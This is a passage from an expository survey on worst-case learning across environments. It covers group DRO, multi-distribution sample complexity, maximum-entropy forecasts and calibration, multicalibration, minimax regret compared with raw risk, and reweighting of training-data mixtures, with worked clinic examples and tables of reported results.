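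| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Equal sampling achieved more than 85% of group DRO's gain on the two image tasks, and the remaining difference on Waterbirds is only about twice its standard error. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did no better than ERM. Equal sampling gives a rare group the same weight regardless of how hard that group is to fit, and the rare group in MultiNLI seems to have received too much weight.

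Some problems have no weights for which the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk also has the lowest weighted average risk, because fixed weights can't express a general preference for evenness. If three predictors have risks (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) in two environments, the third has the lowest worst-case risk, but under any weights its mean is 0.6 and one of the others has a mean of at most 0.5. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind for non-convex losses, which are usual with neural networks. When the losses and the set of models are convex, suitable weights exist (the next section describes them), but finding them means solving the worst-case problem anyway.

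ResNet50 and BERT, the language model used for MultiNLI, are small by the standards of 2026, so these figures don't show how much group DRO would add to a current model. Training with a worst-case objective also doesn't guarantee a good worst-case predictor. Freni and colleagues simulated a regression problem with three environments for which they could calculate the best worst-case predictor exactly. Over 100 runs, a neural network trained with group DRO had a mean squared distance of 11.88 from that predictor. An ordinary random forest, which ignored the environments, had 6.97, and a forest adapted to minimise the largest risk had 2.25.

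*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) notes that, in clinical data, a group may have the highest loss simply because its medical tests reveal the least, which makes some of its risk unavoidable. The paper therefore uses regret, discussed in its own section below.

### What k distributions cost in data

*Multi-distribution learning* studies how much data a worst-case guarantee requires when the learner can choose which of k distributions to draw each record from, and whether this is less than the data needed to learn every distribution separately. The goal is a predictor whose largest risk across the k distributions is within ε of OPT, the smallest worst-case risk that any single predictor in a given class achieves.

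The number of records needed grows with the size of the class. For yes-or-no predictors, theorists measure that size by the *VC dimension* d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Learning one distribution takes about d/ε² records, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, so collecting that many from each of k distributions takes about dk/ε² in total.

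Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, proved that the cost can be a sum instead of a product. For a finite class of M predictors and a failure probability δ, they need on the order of

(log M + k log(k/δ))/ε²

records, where the log M term is what a single distribution would require anyway. *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023) posed the corresponding question for infinite classes as an open problem. Two independent papers answered it later that year. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, reached (d + k)/ε² up to logarithmic factors, which matches the known lower bound. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, came within a slightly larger factor of it.

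With d = 1,000, k = 100 and ε = 0.05, the formulas give 400,000 records for one distribution, 440,000 for all hundred with the new methods, and 40 million for learning each separately. The omitted factors make the absolute numbers unreliable, but the contrast between them is real. Peng concludes that learning many distributions is no harder than learning one. That holds while k is no larger than about d, but with a simple model and thousands of environments, the k/ε² term dominates.

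The two terms come from fitting a predictor and checking it. Fitting a predictor to a mixture takes about d/ε² records, however many distributions are in the mixture. Checking a given predictor's risk on one distribution takes only about 1/ε², so checking all k takes k/ε². The algorithms alternate between these tasks, much as group DRO does. They fit a predictor to the current mixture, measure its loss on every distribution, and exponentially raise the weights of those with high losses. This takes about 1/ε² rounds, and drawing fresh data in each round multiplies the total by that number. Zhang and colleagues reduce the total by reusing records across rounds. Peng reduces it by narrowing the range of losses within each round, so that fewer rounds are needed.

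Adaptive sampling helps because some distributions are harder to learn than others and the learner doesn't know in advance which ones. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, give an example in which a perfect predictor exists but records from one distribution don't help in learning the others. With k = 100 distributions, one needs about d records, ten need d/10 and the other 89 need d/100. The learner first draws d/100 from each, which is enough for the 89 easiest. It then draws d/10 from each of the remaining eleven and finally d from the last one, for a total of about 3.1d. A learner that had to fix the sample sizes in advance would need d from every distribution, or 100d.

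A developer who already has all the data can't reduce the number of records this way, since the method depends on asking for more records where they are needed. Each round may also require another request to every hospital. The same paper proves that when a perfect predictor exists, three rounds are enough to reduce the number of records needed from about dk/ε to about (d√k + k)/ε. In the general case, roughly √k rounds are enough to reach (d + k)/ε².

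The predictor that Zhang and colleagues obtain is randomised, meaning that it picks one of several fitted predictors by chance. In the example with risks (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6), tossing a coin between the first two gives an expected risk of 0.5 in both environments, lower than the third's 0.6. But a hospital may not accept a diagnosis that depends on a coin toss. Zhang and colleagues prove that requiring a single fixed predictor from the class can raise the number of samples needed back to about dk/ε². For finite classes, Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao obtain a fixed classifier with the smaller number of samples, but they guarantee only that its worst-case error is at most 2·OPT + ε. If the best achievable worst-case error, OPT, is 10%, their classifier's could be slightly more than 20%.

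## What the best worst-case predictor looks like: maximum entropy and uneven calibration

The algorithms in the previous section approximate a predictor that we can sometimes write down exactly. Suppose the developer may use any function, and the expected loss is lowest when the outputs are the true probabilities. The best worst-case predictor is then also the best average-case predictor for the weighting of the environments that makes outcomes hardest to predict. Its outputs may not match the true frequencies in any of the environments, so they can mislead anyone who reads them as probabilities.

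### Two clinics

Suppose 20% of patients at clinic 1 have a disease and 70% at clinic 2. The predictor knows nothing about a patient, not even which clinic they attend, so it has to output one probability q for everyone. The *log loss* is −log q for a patient who has the disease and −log(1−q) for one who doesn't. At a clinic with disease rate p, the risk is therefore

−p log q − (1−p) log(1−q).

| Forecast q | Clinic 1 | Clinic 2 | Equal-weight mean | Maximum |
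|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.500 | 1.194 | 0.847 | 1.194 |
| 0.45 | 0.638 | 0.738 | 0.688 | 0.738 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 1.035 | 0.611 | 0.823 | 1.035 |

With equal weights, the best average-case forecast is 0.45, the disease rate in a half-and-half mixture of the clinics. The best worst-case forecast is 0.5. Raising the forecast from 0.45 reduces the larger loss, at clinic 2, until the two losses are equal at 0.5. Above 0.5, clinic 1 has the larger loss, and it keeps growing. The forecast of 0.5 is 30 percentage points too high at clinic 1 and 20 points too low at clinic 2, so it is calibrated at neither. Minimising the largest regret gives a third forecast, derived in a later section.

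A forecast of 0.5 is also the best average-case forecast if clinic 1 has weight 0.4 and clinic 2 has weight 0.6, because the disease rate in that mixture is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.5. These are called the *least favourable weights* because under any others, a developer who knew the weights could get the average loss below 0.693.

The best worst-case forecast doesn't always make the two losses equal. If the disease rates were 0.1 and 0.3, the best forecast would be 0.3, with a loss of 0.441 at clinic 1 and 0.611 at clinic 2. Changing the forecast in either direction would raise the loss at clinic 2, which is already the larger. All the weight is then on clinic 2, and the forecast is calibrated there but is three times the true rate at clinic 1.

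### When the order of play doesn't matter

*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) describes the worst-case problem as a game. A Decision Maker picks a predictor f, an imaginary opponent called Nature picks a distribution P from the uncertainty set, and the Decision Maker incurs the expected loss R_P(f). The result is max_P min_f R_P(f) if Nature chooses first, and min_f max_P R_P(f), which is the worst-case standard, if the Decision Maker does. The first value can't exceed the second, because whoever moves later can respond to the other's choice.

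A *minimax theorem* gives conditions under which the two values are equal. In a standard version, the uncertainty set and the set of predictors are convex (they contain all mixtures of their members) and compact (roughly, bounded and including their own limits), and the loss is continuous and convex in the prediction.

The uncertainty set has to be convex, as the clinic example shows. If the set contains only the two clinics and Nature moves first, Nature's best choice is clinic 2. The developer then forecasts 0.7 and loses 0.611, which is less than 0.693. Adding every mixture of the clinics raises this loss to 0.693, because Nature can then choose the 40/60 mixture. The mixtures don't change the developer's problem, as the previous section showed.

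The set of predictors can also cause a gap. In the earlier example with risks (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6), if Nature moves first, the most loss it can force is 0.5, by mixing the two environments evenly. If the developer moves first and can't randomise, they lose at least 0.6.

When the two values are equal and both players have a best choice, those choices form a *saddle point* (P\*, f\*), meaning that f\* is the best predictor for P\* and P\* is the worst distribution for f\*. With a list of environments, P\* is a mixture of them, so f\* minimises an ordinary weighted average of its losses in those environments. For restricted models, Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this result that requires the loss to be convex in the model's parameters.

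The saddle point also explains when environments have equal risk. Under the least favourable weights, the average risk of f\* equals its largest risk. Since no environment's risk can exceed the largest, every environment with positive weight must have that risk. An environment with zero weight can have a lower risk, as clinic 1 did when the rates were 0.1 and 0.3.

### Forecasting for the hardest distribution

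A loss on probability forecasts is *proper* if reporting the true probabilities always minimises the expected loss, and *strictly proper* if nothing else does. Log loss and squared error on probabilities are both strictly proper. The *generalised entropy* of a distribution is the lowest expected loss that somebody who knew the distribution could achieve:

H(P) = min_a E_P[ℓ(a, Y)].

For log loss, H is Shannon entropy, −Σ p(y) log p(y). It is 0.500 at clinic 1, 0.611 at clinic 2 and 0.693 for the 40/60 mixture. For squared-error prediction of a number, H is the variance, and for the 0-or-1 loss it is one minus the probability of the most likely outcome.

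If Nature moves first, the Decision Maker's best response to P has expected loss H(P), the entropy of P, so Nature should choose the P with the highest entropy. At a saddle point, the best worst-case forecast is also the best forecast for this maximum-entropy P. If the loss is strictly proper, that forecast is P itself. The Decision Maker should therefore forecast as if the data came from the distribution in the set that is hardest to predict.

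Grünwald and Dawid prove this under several sets of conditions. The simplest set requires finitely many outcomes, a bounded loss, a closed and convex uncertainty set, and a technical condition on the available actions. Log loss has no upper bound, so they give other theorems that can cover it. They say they neither advocate nor criticise the worst-case approach.

Predictors usually have features, and Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, extend the result to this case by using conditional entropy, the entropy of Y given x averaged over the inputs x. Verma and colleagues apply the idea to multi-distribution learning. For a list of environments, the best worst-case predictor is P_Q(y | x) from the section on averaging, with the least favourable weights in place of Q.

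Some familiar methods are worst-case predictors. Farnia and Tse consider the set of all distributions that match the training data in the distribution of the inputs, the average of Y², and the average product of Y with each input. The squared-error risk of a linear predictor depends only on these quantities, so it is the same throughout the set. The set also contains a distribution in which Y is the least-squares line plus independent noise, and under that distribution no function has lower risk than the line. Any other function therefore has a worst-case risk at least as high as the line's. Fitting a line by ordinary ERM thus solves a worst-case problem in which any function is allowed. With log loss, a similar argument leads to logistic regression.

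### Calibration error and refinement

Low risk and calibration are different properties, and a proper loss combines them. Take all the cases in one environment for which the predictor outputs v, and let r be the fraction that have the disease. Write L(r, v) for their expected loss. The lowest expected loss that any single output could give these cases is H(r), so

L(r, v) = [L(r, v) − H(r)] + H(r).

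The bracket is zero when v = r, and it can't be negative because the loss is proper. Its average over the predictor's outputs is the *calibration error*. The average of H(r) is the *refinement error*, which is low when the outputs separate patients who will have the disease from those who won't. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derives the general form of this split.

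Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 10% risk and the other half a 90% risk. A forecast of 0.5 for everyone has no calibration error but a refinement error of 0.693. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8, respectively, have a calibration error of 0.037 and a refinement error of 0.325, so their total log loss is 0.362, much lower than that of the calibrated forecast.

Verma and colleagues use the split to bound the calibration error of the best worst-case predictor. Let H\* be the maximum entropy over the set. The predictor's risk in any distribution Q of the set is at most H\*, and its refinement error there is at least H(Q), the lowest risk achievable in Q (with features, a conditional entropy). Subtracting gives

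calibration error in Q ≤ H\* − H(Q).

The bound is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 at clinic 1 and 0.693 − 0.611 = 0.082 at clinic 2. Both bounds are exact because the clinics tie for the largest risk and there are no features. The forecast is worse calibrated at the clinic whose patients are easier to predict.

The bound can be loose, and the paper gives no informative lower bound. With disease rates of 0.1 and 0.3, the bound on clinic 1's calibration error is 0.286, but the actual error is 0.116. The error can be zero when the bound is large. Suppose one kind of record means a 10% risk at both clinics and another kind means a 50% risk at both. The first kind makes up 90% of records at clinic 1 and 10% at clinic 2. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 are then optimal and calibrated at both clinics, although the bound for clinic 1 is 0.294. Differences in difficulty therefore produce miscalibration only if the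 same record also means different risks in different environments.

Verma and colleagues describe a "fundamental" trade-off between calibration and refinement. The trade-off is exact in every environment with positive weight, because the two errors there add up to H\*, so a predictor that separates patients better must be worse calibrated. In the other environments, both errors can be low.

Uneven calibration has two possible remedies. Each clinic can recalibrate the forecasts on its own patients, but this requires labelled data from the clinic and gives up on a single predictor. Alternatively, a developer who uses a ball around the training distribution can measure distance in a way that limits differences in entropy. If the entropies of two distributions never differ by more than κ times their distance, a ball of radius ε keeps the calibration error below 2κε. The paper recommends the Kullback–Leibler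 divergence for log loss, but no constant κ works for it. Moving a disease rate from 0.20 to 0.21 changes the entropy by 0.0136, while the divergence is only 0.0003, and the ratio of entropy change to divergence grows without limit as the shift shrinks. Total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event, works if the loss is bounded.

These results describe an ideal predictor, with no limit on its form and no sampling error. A linear model with the lowest worst-case risk may still be the best linear model for some mixture, but it needn't be calibrated even on that mixture. The paper doesn't analyse particular algorithms or report experiments.

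### Decisions with other costs

Clinics use forecasts to make decisions, and the losses from those decisions may have little to do with the training loss. Whatever those losses are, if a forecast is calibrated and a clinic always takes the action with the lowest expected loss according to it, the clinic does at least as well on average as with any other rule based on the forecast alone. Verma and colleagues argue that a worst-case predictor offers less, because its guarantee carries over only to losses that are "consistent" with the training loss, meaning that the same distribution maximises the generalised entropy for both.

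Suppose a missed case has a loss of 6, a needless treatment has a loss of 4, and correct decisions have no loss. Treatment is then worthwhile if the probability of disease is above 0.4. With a forecast of 0.5, both clinics treat everyone, and the average loss per patient is 3.2 at clinic 1 and 1.2 at clinic 2. If clinic 1 had known its true rate of 0.2, it would have treated nobody, for an average loss of 1.2. Acting on the forecast doesn't minimise the worst-case loss either. Treating everyone has a lower worst case than treating nobody, but treating a random 60% of patients lowers it further, to 2.4 at both clinics. The hardest mixture for these losses has a disease rate of 0.4, whereas the hardest for log loss has a rate of 0.5.

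Consistency isn't always enough. If both kinds of error have a loss of 1, the hardest mixture again has a rate of 0.5, so this loss is consistent with log loss. But at 0.5 the two actions have the same expected loss, so the forecast gives no reason to prefer either. Treating everyone is wrong for 80% of clinic 1's patients, while deciding by coin toss is wrong for 50% at both clinics. Grünwald and Dawid point out this difficulty with the 0-or-1 loss, and one of their results avoids it by requiring that all the best actions for a distribution have equal expected loss under every distribution in the set. A choice between two actions fails this condition whenever the treatment threshold lies strictly between the clinics' rates, because the hardest mixture is then exactly at the threshold.

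### Multicalibration

Another way to define uniform quality is to require calibration in every group. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced *multicalibration* as a fairness standard in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They were concerned that a lender could give every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average chance of repaying a loan. These forecasts are calibrated for the group but too low for its creditworthy members. Multicalibration requires calibration in a large collection of overlapping groups, such as all those a small decision tree can pick out from the data. If the creditworthy members form one of these groups, the lender's forecasts must be calibrated for them too.

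For a collection G of groups, with g(x) = 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, a common measure of the error is

max_{g∈G} Σ_v |E[g(X) · 1{f(X) = v} · (v − Y)]|.

Here 1{f(X) = v} is 1 for cases with forecast v and 0 otherwise. An error of at most ε gives little protection to small groups, because the average miscalibration within a group that makes up a share s of the population can be as large as ε/s. For groups with a share below ε, the guarantee rules out nothing.

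Multicalibration is compatible with accuracy on a single distribution, because the true conditional probabilities satisfy it for every collection of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues start from any predictor and repeatedly look for a group and an output value where the average outcome differs from the forecast, then correct the forecasts there. Correcting an average error of Δ for a share s of the population lowers the mean squared error by sΔ², so the process ends without reducing accuracy. With a suitable collection of groups, the resulting predictor can also serve many different losses. This property is called *omniprediction*, and the worst-case forecast for the two clinics lacked something close to it.

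However, because the groups depend only on the input, the guarantee is limited in how far it extends to new environments. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) first considers environments that differ only in which inputs are common. It allows groups with fractional or larger weights, so that g(x) can represent how much more common x is in a new environment. A predictor that is multicalibrated for these weights stays calibrated in the new environment, and if the collection of weights is rich enough, its risk there is close to the lowest achievable. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to training data from several environments.

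If the same input has different disease rates in different environments, the weights have to depend on the outcome as well. Wu and colleagues show that multicalibration then amounts to *invariance*, meaning that a given output has the same average outcome in every environment. A useful predictor with this property may not exist. With no features, no forecast is calibrated at both clinics, because their disease rates are 0.2 and 0.7. But suppose both clinics use a test, and at each clinic 80% of patients who test positive have the disease, against 10% of those who test negative. Forecasts of 0.8 and 0.1 are then calibrated at both clinics. The overall rates are still 0.2 and 0.7 if one-seventh of clinic 1's patients and six-sevenths of clinic 2's test positive.

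Multicalibration requires more data than calibration alone. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that about 1/ε³ records are necessary and sufficient when the number of groups grows moderately as ε shrinks. Plain calibration, or multicalibration for a fixed number of groups, takes about 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the first bound is a million records and the second is 10,000. The proof of the lower bound uses an example with roughly 1/ε different inputs. The groups force the learner to estimate the disease rate of each input to within about ε, which takes 1/ε² records per input. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) finds that forecasting k linked quantities, such as a mean and a variance, takes about 1/ε^(k+2) records for k of at least 2.

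The first algorithms to need only 1/ε³ records produced randomised predictors. In multi-distribution learning, a fixed predictor can require far more data than a randomised one. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) shows that this is not true of multicalibration, where earlier fixed predictors needed about 1/ε⁶ records. Drawing one random forecast for each kind of patient and keeping it can ruin calibration when some kinds are common. Their algorithm therefore restricts the forecasts for each kind to a confidence interval around its observed disease rate. The interval is narrow for common kinds, so fixing their forecasts changes little.

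These algorithms have to go through the groups one by one, which is impossible for very large collections. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives a method that instead searches the collection with a standard ERM routine. It needs about d/ε³ records, where d is the VC dimension of the collection, compared with 1/ε³ + d/ε² for a learner with unlimited computing power. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is a billion records compared with 11 million. When d is at least about 1/ε, any method that makes a reasonable number of calls to such a routine needs at least d/ε³ records, up to logarithmic factors.

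Checking someone else's predictor can be harder than training one. Okoroafor proves that for some collections, approximating a given predictor's multicalibration error is NP-hard, although a developer could train a multicalibrated predictor efficiently. A regulator could instead check *swap multicalibration*, a stricter standard that takes the worst group separately for each output value. The ERM routine can estimate a predictor's swap multicalibration error efficiently.

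## Comparing with the best achievable in each environment: regret in place of raw risk

The forecast of 0.5 has the same log loss at the two clinics, but not the same regret. If F is the set of allowed predictors, the regret of f in environment e is

Regretₑ(f) = Rₑ(f) − min_{g∈F} Rₑ(g).

The lowest achievable loss is 0.500 at clinic 1 and 0.611 at clinic 2, so the forecast has the larger regret at clinic 1. To minimise the larger regret, the developer lowers the forecast until the two regrets are equal. That happens when log(q/(1−q)) = 2(0.500 − 0.611), which gives a forecast q of about 0.445 and a regret of 0.133 at each clinic. (Information theorists apply the same criterion to forecasts of whole sequences, which a later section covers.)

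As noted in the first section, switching from risk to regret leaves the average-case choice unchanged, but it can change the worst-case choice because a different environment can become the worst one.

### A noisy environment can take over the worst case

Agarwal and Zhang show this with a small example. The predictor must give one number, and the loss is squared error. In one distribution the outcome is always 0.1. In the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the best estimate is 0.5, which still has a risk of 0.25. The predictor can choose only 0.3 or 0.6.

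| Estimate | Risk, constant | Risk, coin | Largest risk | Regret, constant | Regret, coin | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

Minimax risk gives 0.6, which lowers the risk on the coin by 0.03 and raises it on the constant by 0.21. The coin determines this choice because its risk is the largest, even though nearly all of that risk remains whatever the estimate. Minimax regret gives 0.3.

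If any number is allowed, the minimax-risk prediction is 0.5, the coin's mean, so the constant distribution has no effect on it. The minimax-regret prediction is 0.3, halfway between the two means.

Freni and colleagues give a general condition for this kind of takeover. Let fₑ(x) be the mean outcome for input x in environment e, and σₑ² the noise variance, the average squared error that remains even when the prediction is fₑ. The squared-error risk is then

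Rₑ(f) = σₑ² + E[(fₑ(X) − f(X))²].

Suppose the inputs have the same distribution in every environment, and call the noisiest environment m. If σₘ² is at least σₑ² + E[(fₑ(X) − fₘ(X))²] for every other environment e, then fₘ minimises the largest risk, and the other environments have no influence on it. The coin meets this condition, since 0.25 is more than 0 + 0.16. When every fₑ is an allowed predictor, regret is the second term of the risk, E[(fₑ(X) − f(X))²], which does not depend on the noise.

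### Subtracting the risk of a baseline

Regret isn't the only way to remove the noise. *Negative reward* subtracts the risk of predicting zero for everyone:

Rₑ(f) − Eₑ[Y²].

It measures how much f improves on that baseline, with the sign reversed so that lower is better. Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced it for linear models in 2015. The three criteria give completely different results for the constant and the coin.

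| Estimate | Largest risk | Largest negative reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Each of these estimates is the best possible by one criterion. Under negative reward, the best estimate is 0.1 because it is the environment mean closest to zero. If the environments' means had opposite signs, the best estimate would be zero. This caution makes sense when zero means "no effect" and a developer wants to claim an effect only if it has the same direction everywhere, but less so for house prices or blood pressure, where zero is an arbitrary guess. With a baseline of 1 instead of 0, the best estimate in the example would move from 0.1 to 0.5.

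In *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data*, Zhang, Huang and Imai (2026) compare the same three criteria for predicting how much a treatment will help a given person at a new site. They find that minimax risk overfits to noisy sites and that the baseline version depends heavily on the choice of baseline, so they recommend regret. They assume that the new site's treatment effects are a weighted average of the known sites' effects and that the researcher knows which kinds of people the new site has. The predictor that minimizes the largest regret is then a weighted average of the models fitted at each site. The weights depend only on those models, so the sites don't have to share individual records.

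With squared error and a common distribution of inputs, a site's regret is the squared distance between the predictor and that site's true function. Minimising the largest regret therefore finds the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the sites' functions. Using regret stops a noisy site from dominating, but an unusual site still can. If nine sites have an effect of 0.1 and one has an effect of 0.9, the centre is 0.5, while the average is 0.18.

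### When raw risk chooses better

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which they think minimax risk makes the better choice. It has three predictors and two environments.

| Predictor | Risk, env. 1 | Risk, env. 2 | Largest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| f₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| f₃ | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

(In the original, f₃'s risk in environment 1 is 0.5 plus an unspecified small amount.) Minimax risk selects f₃, while minimax regret selects f₂, whose risk is 0.01 lower than f₃'s in environment 1 and 0.5 higher in environment 2.

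f₁ causes this disagreement between the two criteria. Neither selects it, but its perfect score in environment 1 sets the benchmark there, which gives f₂ and f₃ a large regret. Without f₁, the largest regret would be 0.5 for f₂ and 0.01 for f₃, so minimax regret would also select f₃. Removing a candidate that wasn't selected can therefore change the choice under minimax regret, though not under minimax risk. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that such cases arise when the best predictors for different environments are very different, possibly because of overfitting. A developer who uses regret should therefore check carefully where the benchmarks come from.

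There is also an ethical reason to prefer raw risk. A wrong diagnosis harms a patient just as much when every other model would also have been wrong. If a hospital's patients already face many unavoidable errors, a developer may think that preventing one more error there matters more than preventing one elsewhere. Regret leaves out unavoidable errors, so it can't reflect this priority. It is useful for finding where the choice of predictor causes harm, but raw risk better suits a developer who cares about how badly off people end up.

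### What carries over to new environments

The largest risk over a list of environments is also the largest over all their mixtures, as an earlier section showed. For regret this needs an extra step, because the benchmark changes with the mixture. Freni and colleagues supply it. If a mixture gives environment e the weight qₑ, then

min_g Σ qₑRₑ(g) ≥ Σ qₑ min_g Rₑ(g),

since one predictor for the whole mixture can't beat a separate best predictor for each part. The regret in the mixture is therefore at most the weighted average of the regrets in its parts, and so at most the largest of them.

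Regret also has an advantage in new environments that are not mixtures of the known ones. The earlier guarantee for squared error covered environments whose mean outcome is a weighted average of the known ones, but it required equal noise in every environment. The corresponding guarantees for regret and negative reward hold with any amount of noise, though they still require the same distribution of inputs everywhere. For regret, the allowed predictors must also include the weighted averages of the known mean functions. Extra noise at a hospital raises the risk of every predictor equally, including the best one, so it cancels when one risk is subtracted from another.

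### Estimating the benchmark

The drawback of regret is that the developer has to estimate the lowest achievable risk in each environment, which is particularly difficult when an environment has few records. If the developer uses the training error of a flexible model fitted to those records alone, the estimate will be unrealistically low, so the environment's estimated regret will tend to be too high.

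With enough data, though, regret can be easier to control than risk. Agarwal and Zhang assume n training records from one distribution and test distributions that reweight it, making no kind of case more than B times as common. For bounded losses that don't change abruptly with the prediction, their method's largest regret exceeds the lowest achievable by a term of order B/√n. For squared error and a convex set of predictors, the term falls to order B/n, while the worst-case risk of the usual method can't approach its optimum faster than 1/√n. Quadrupling the data then cuts the excess by about three-quarters for regret but only by half for risk.

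Freni and colleagues built random forests for all three criteria. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which divides the inputs into regions and predicts one number per region, normally the mean outcome of the training records there. Their preferred version grows the trees in the usual way, then recalculates all of a tree's numbers together to solve

min_θ maxₑ (1/nₑ) Σ (yᵢ − θ_{t(i)})²,

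where nₑ is the number of records in environment e, the sum runs over those records, and t(i) is the region that contains record i. The problem is convex, so standard solvers can handle it. To use regret instead, the researchers subtract from each environment's term the error of a tree fitted to that environment alone. For negative reward they subtract the mean of y².

In a simulation with three environments, the squared-error version reduced the largest error from 24.88 for an ordinary forest to 16.75, close to the theoretical optimum of 16.58. The pooled error rose from 12.82 to 13.65. Using the worst-case error to choose the regions as well made little difference to the largest error (16.54) and took almost 40 times as long. When all the environments were identical, the worst-case forest did about as well as the ordinary one. In other simulations with at least five environments, forests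 trained to minimize worst-case regret or negative reward also had lower worst-case values of that criterion than ordinary forests.

The researchers also predicted house values in California from 1990 census data, treating the 25 largest counties as environments. They trained on 20 counties at a time and tested on the other five. The table shows the squared error in the worst of the five test counties.

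| Test counties | Ordinary forest | Worst-case squared error | Worst-case negative reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group I | 1.269 | 1.180 | 2.295 | 1.452 |
| Group II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.485 | 0.403 |
| Group III | 0.765 | 0.586 | 1.683 | 0.946 |
| Group IV | 0.785 | 0.758 | 1.004 | 0.839 |
| Group V | 0.508 | 0.490 | 1.063 | 0.546 |

The squared-error version did best in four groups, and three of its improvements on the ordinary forest were statistically significant. It also beat the ordinary forest in 126 of 200 random choices of test counties. The regret version was the best method in group II but slightly worse than the ordinary forest in every other group. Negative reward did badly because it pulled predictions towards zero. However, the table scores every method by largest squared error, which only the squared-error version was built to minimise, so it doesn't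 show whether the regret version had the lowest regret in new counties.

### Excess loss and the choice of training data

The developers of a language model have to decide how much of its training text should be web pages, code, encyclopaedia articles and so on. If they minimised the largest raw loss over these domains, they would train mostly on whatever text is hardest to predict, even if no model could predict it better. DoReMi, a method that Xie and colleagues published in 2023, uses *excess loss* instead. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, write its objective as

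min_θ max_w Σ wᵢ[Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(ref)],

where Lᵢ is the average loss per unit of text in domain i, the weights wᵢ add up to 1, and "ref" is a reference model. The developers first train a small reference model on an even mixture. They then train a second small model with the group DRO algorithm, raising the weights of domains where it lags behind the reference. The averages of those weights over the whole run become the proportions for training the large model.

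Excess loss is only a stand-in for regret, because the reference model isn't the best achievable. Sima, Xue and Guo (2026), in *ProMix*, illustrate the idea with two domains. In domain A, the lowest achievable loss is 0.90, and both the reference and the model in training have reached it. In domain B, the lowest achievable loss is 0.20, but the reference has a loss of 0.50 and the model in training has 0.60. Raw loss puts all the weight on A, where no improvement is possible. Excess loss puts it on B, where the excess is 0.10 compared with 0 in A, though the true regret in B is 0.40. Excess loss ranks the domains correctly here, but a poor reference could reverse the ranking. If the reference had a loss of 0.65 in B, the excess there would be −0.05, and A would get the weight again.

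Sima and colleagues tested the idea on robots that learn from recorded demonstrations, using about 9,500 demonstrations in seven domains, such as opening doors and inserting pegs. They searched for the weights using a model with 15 million trainable parameters, then used those weights to train a model with 50 million.

| Training mixture | Average success (%) | Worst domain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 68.4 | 51.4 |
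| Raw worst-case loss | 72.4 | 54.2 |
| Excess loss | 76.2 | 68.5 |
| Excess loss, no penalty on uneven weights | 73.8 | 48.7 |

Raw worst-case loss improved the worst domain by less than three points over equal weights, even though the researchers gave that search 50% more steps. Its weights kept concentrating on a single domain. With excess loss, the gain was 17 points. The last row shows that without a penalty to keep the weights from becoming too uneven, the excess-loss weights also collapsed onto one domain, and the worst domain did worse than under equal weights. Sima and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on a reference model that is competent in every domain.

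For language models, Yuan and colleagues criticise DoReMi as unstable and inefficient. Training usually goes through the text only once, so each update of the domain weights relies on a small, noisy batch of new text. The weights swing back and forth, and getting a usable average can take much of the training data. Their method learns a probability distribution over the weights, which smooths the swings. It also replaces the worst-case objective with a low loss on a validation set that the developer picks.

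They compared the resulting mixtures by training models of 1 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens (short pieces of text) and averaging accuracy over 13 benchmarks. DoReMi's mixture reached 47.94%, compared with 45.75% for proportions chosen by people. RegMix, which predicts the best mixture from many small training runs, reached 48.22%. The new method reached 48.50%, and its search used about one-87th of the computation that DoReMi's did. Training on web pages alone gave 47.83%, only 0.11 points below DoReMi. DoReMi compared better with the other methods in a second test built around computer code and the Enron company's emails, where it scored 38.18%, against 33.15% for RegMix and 38.35% for the new method.

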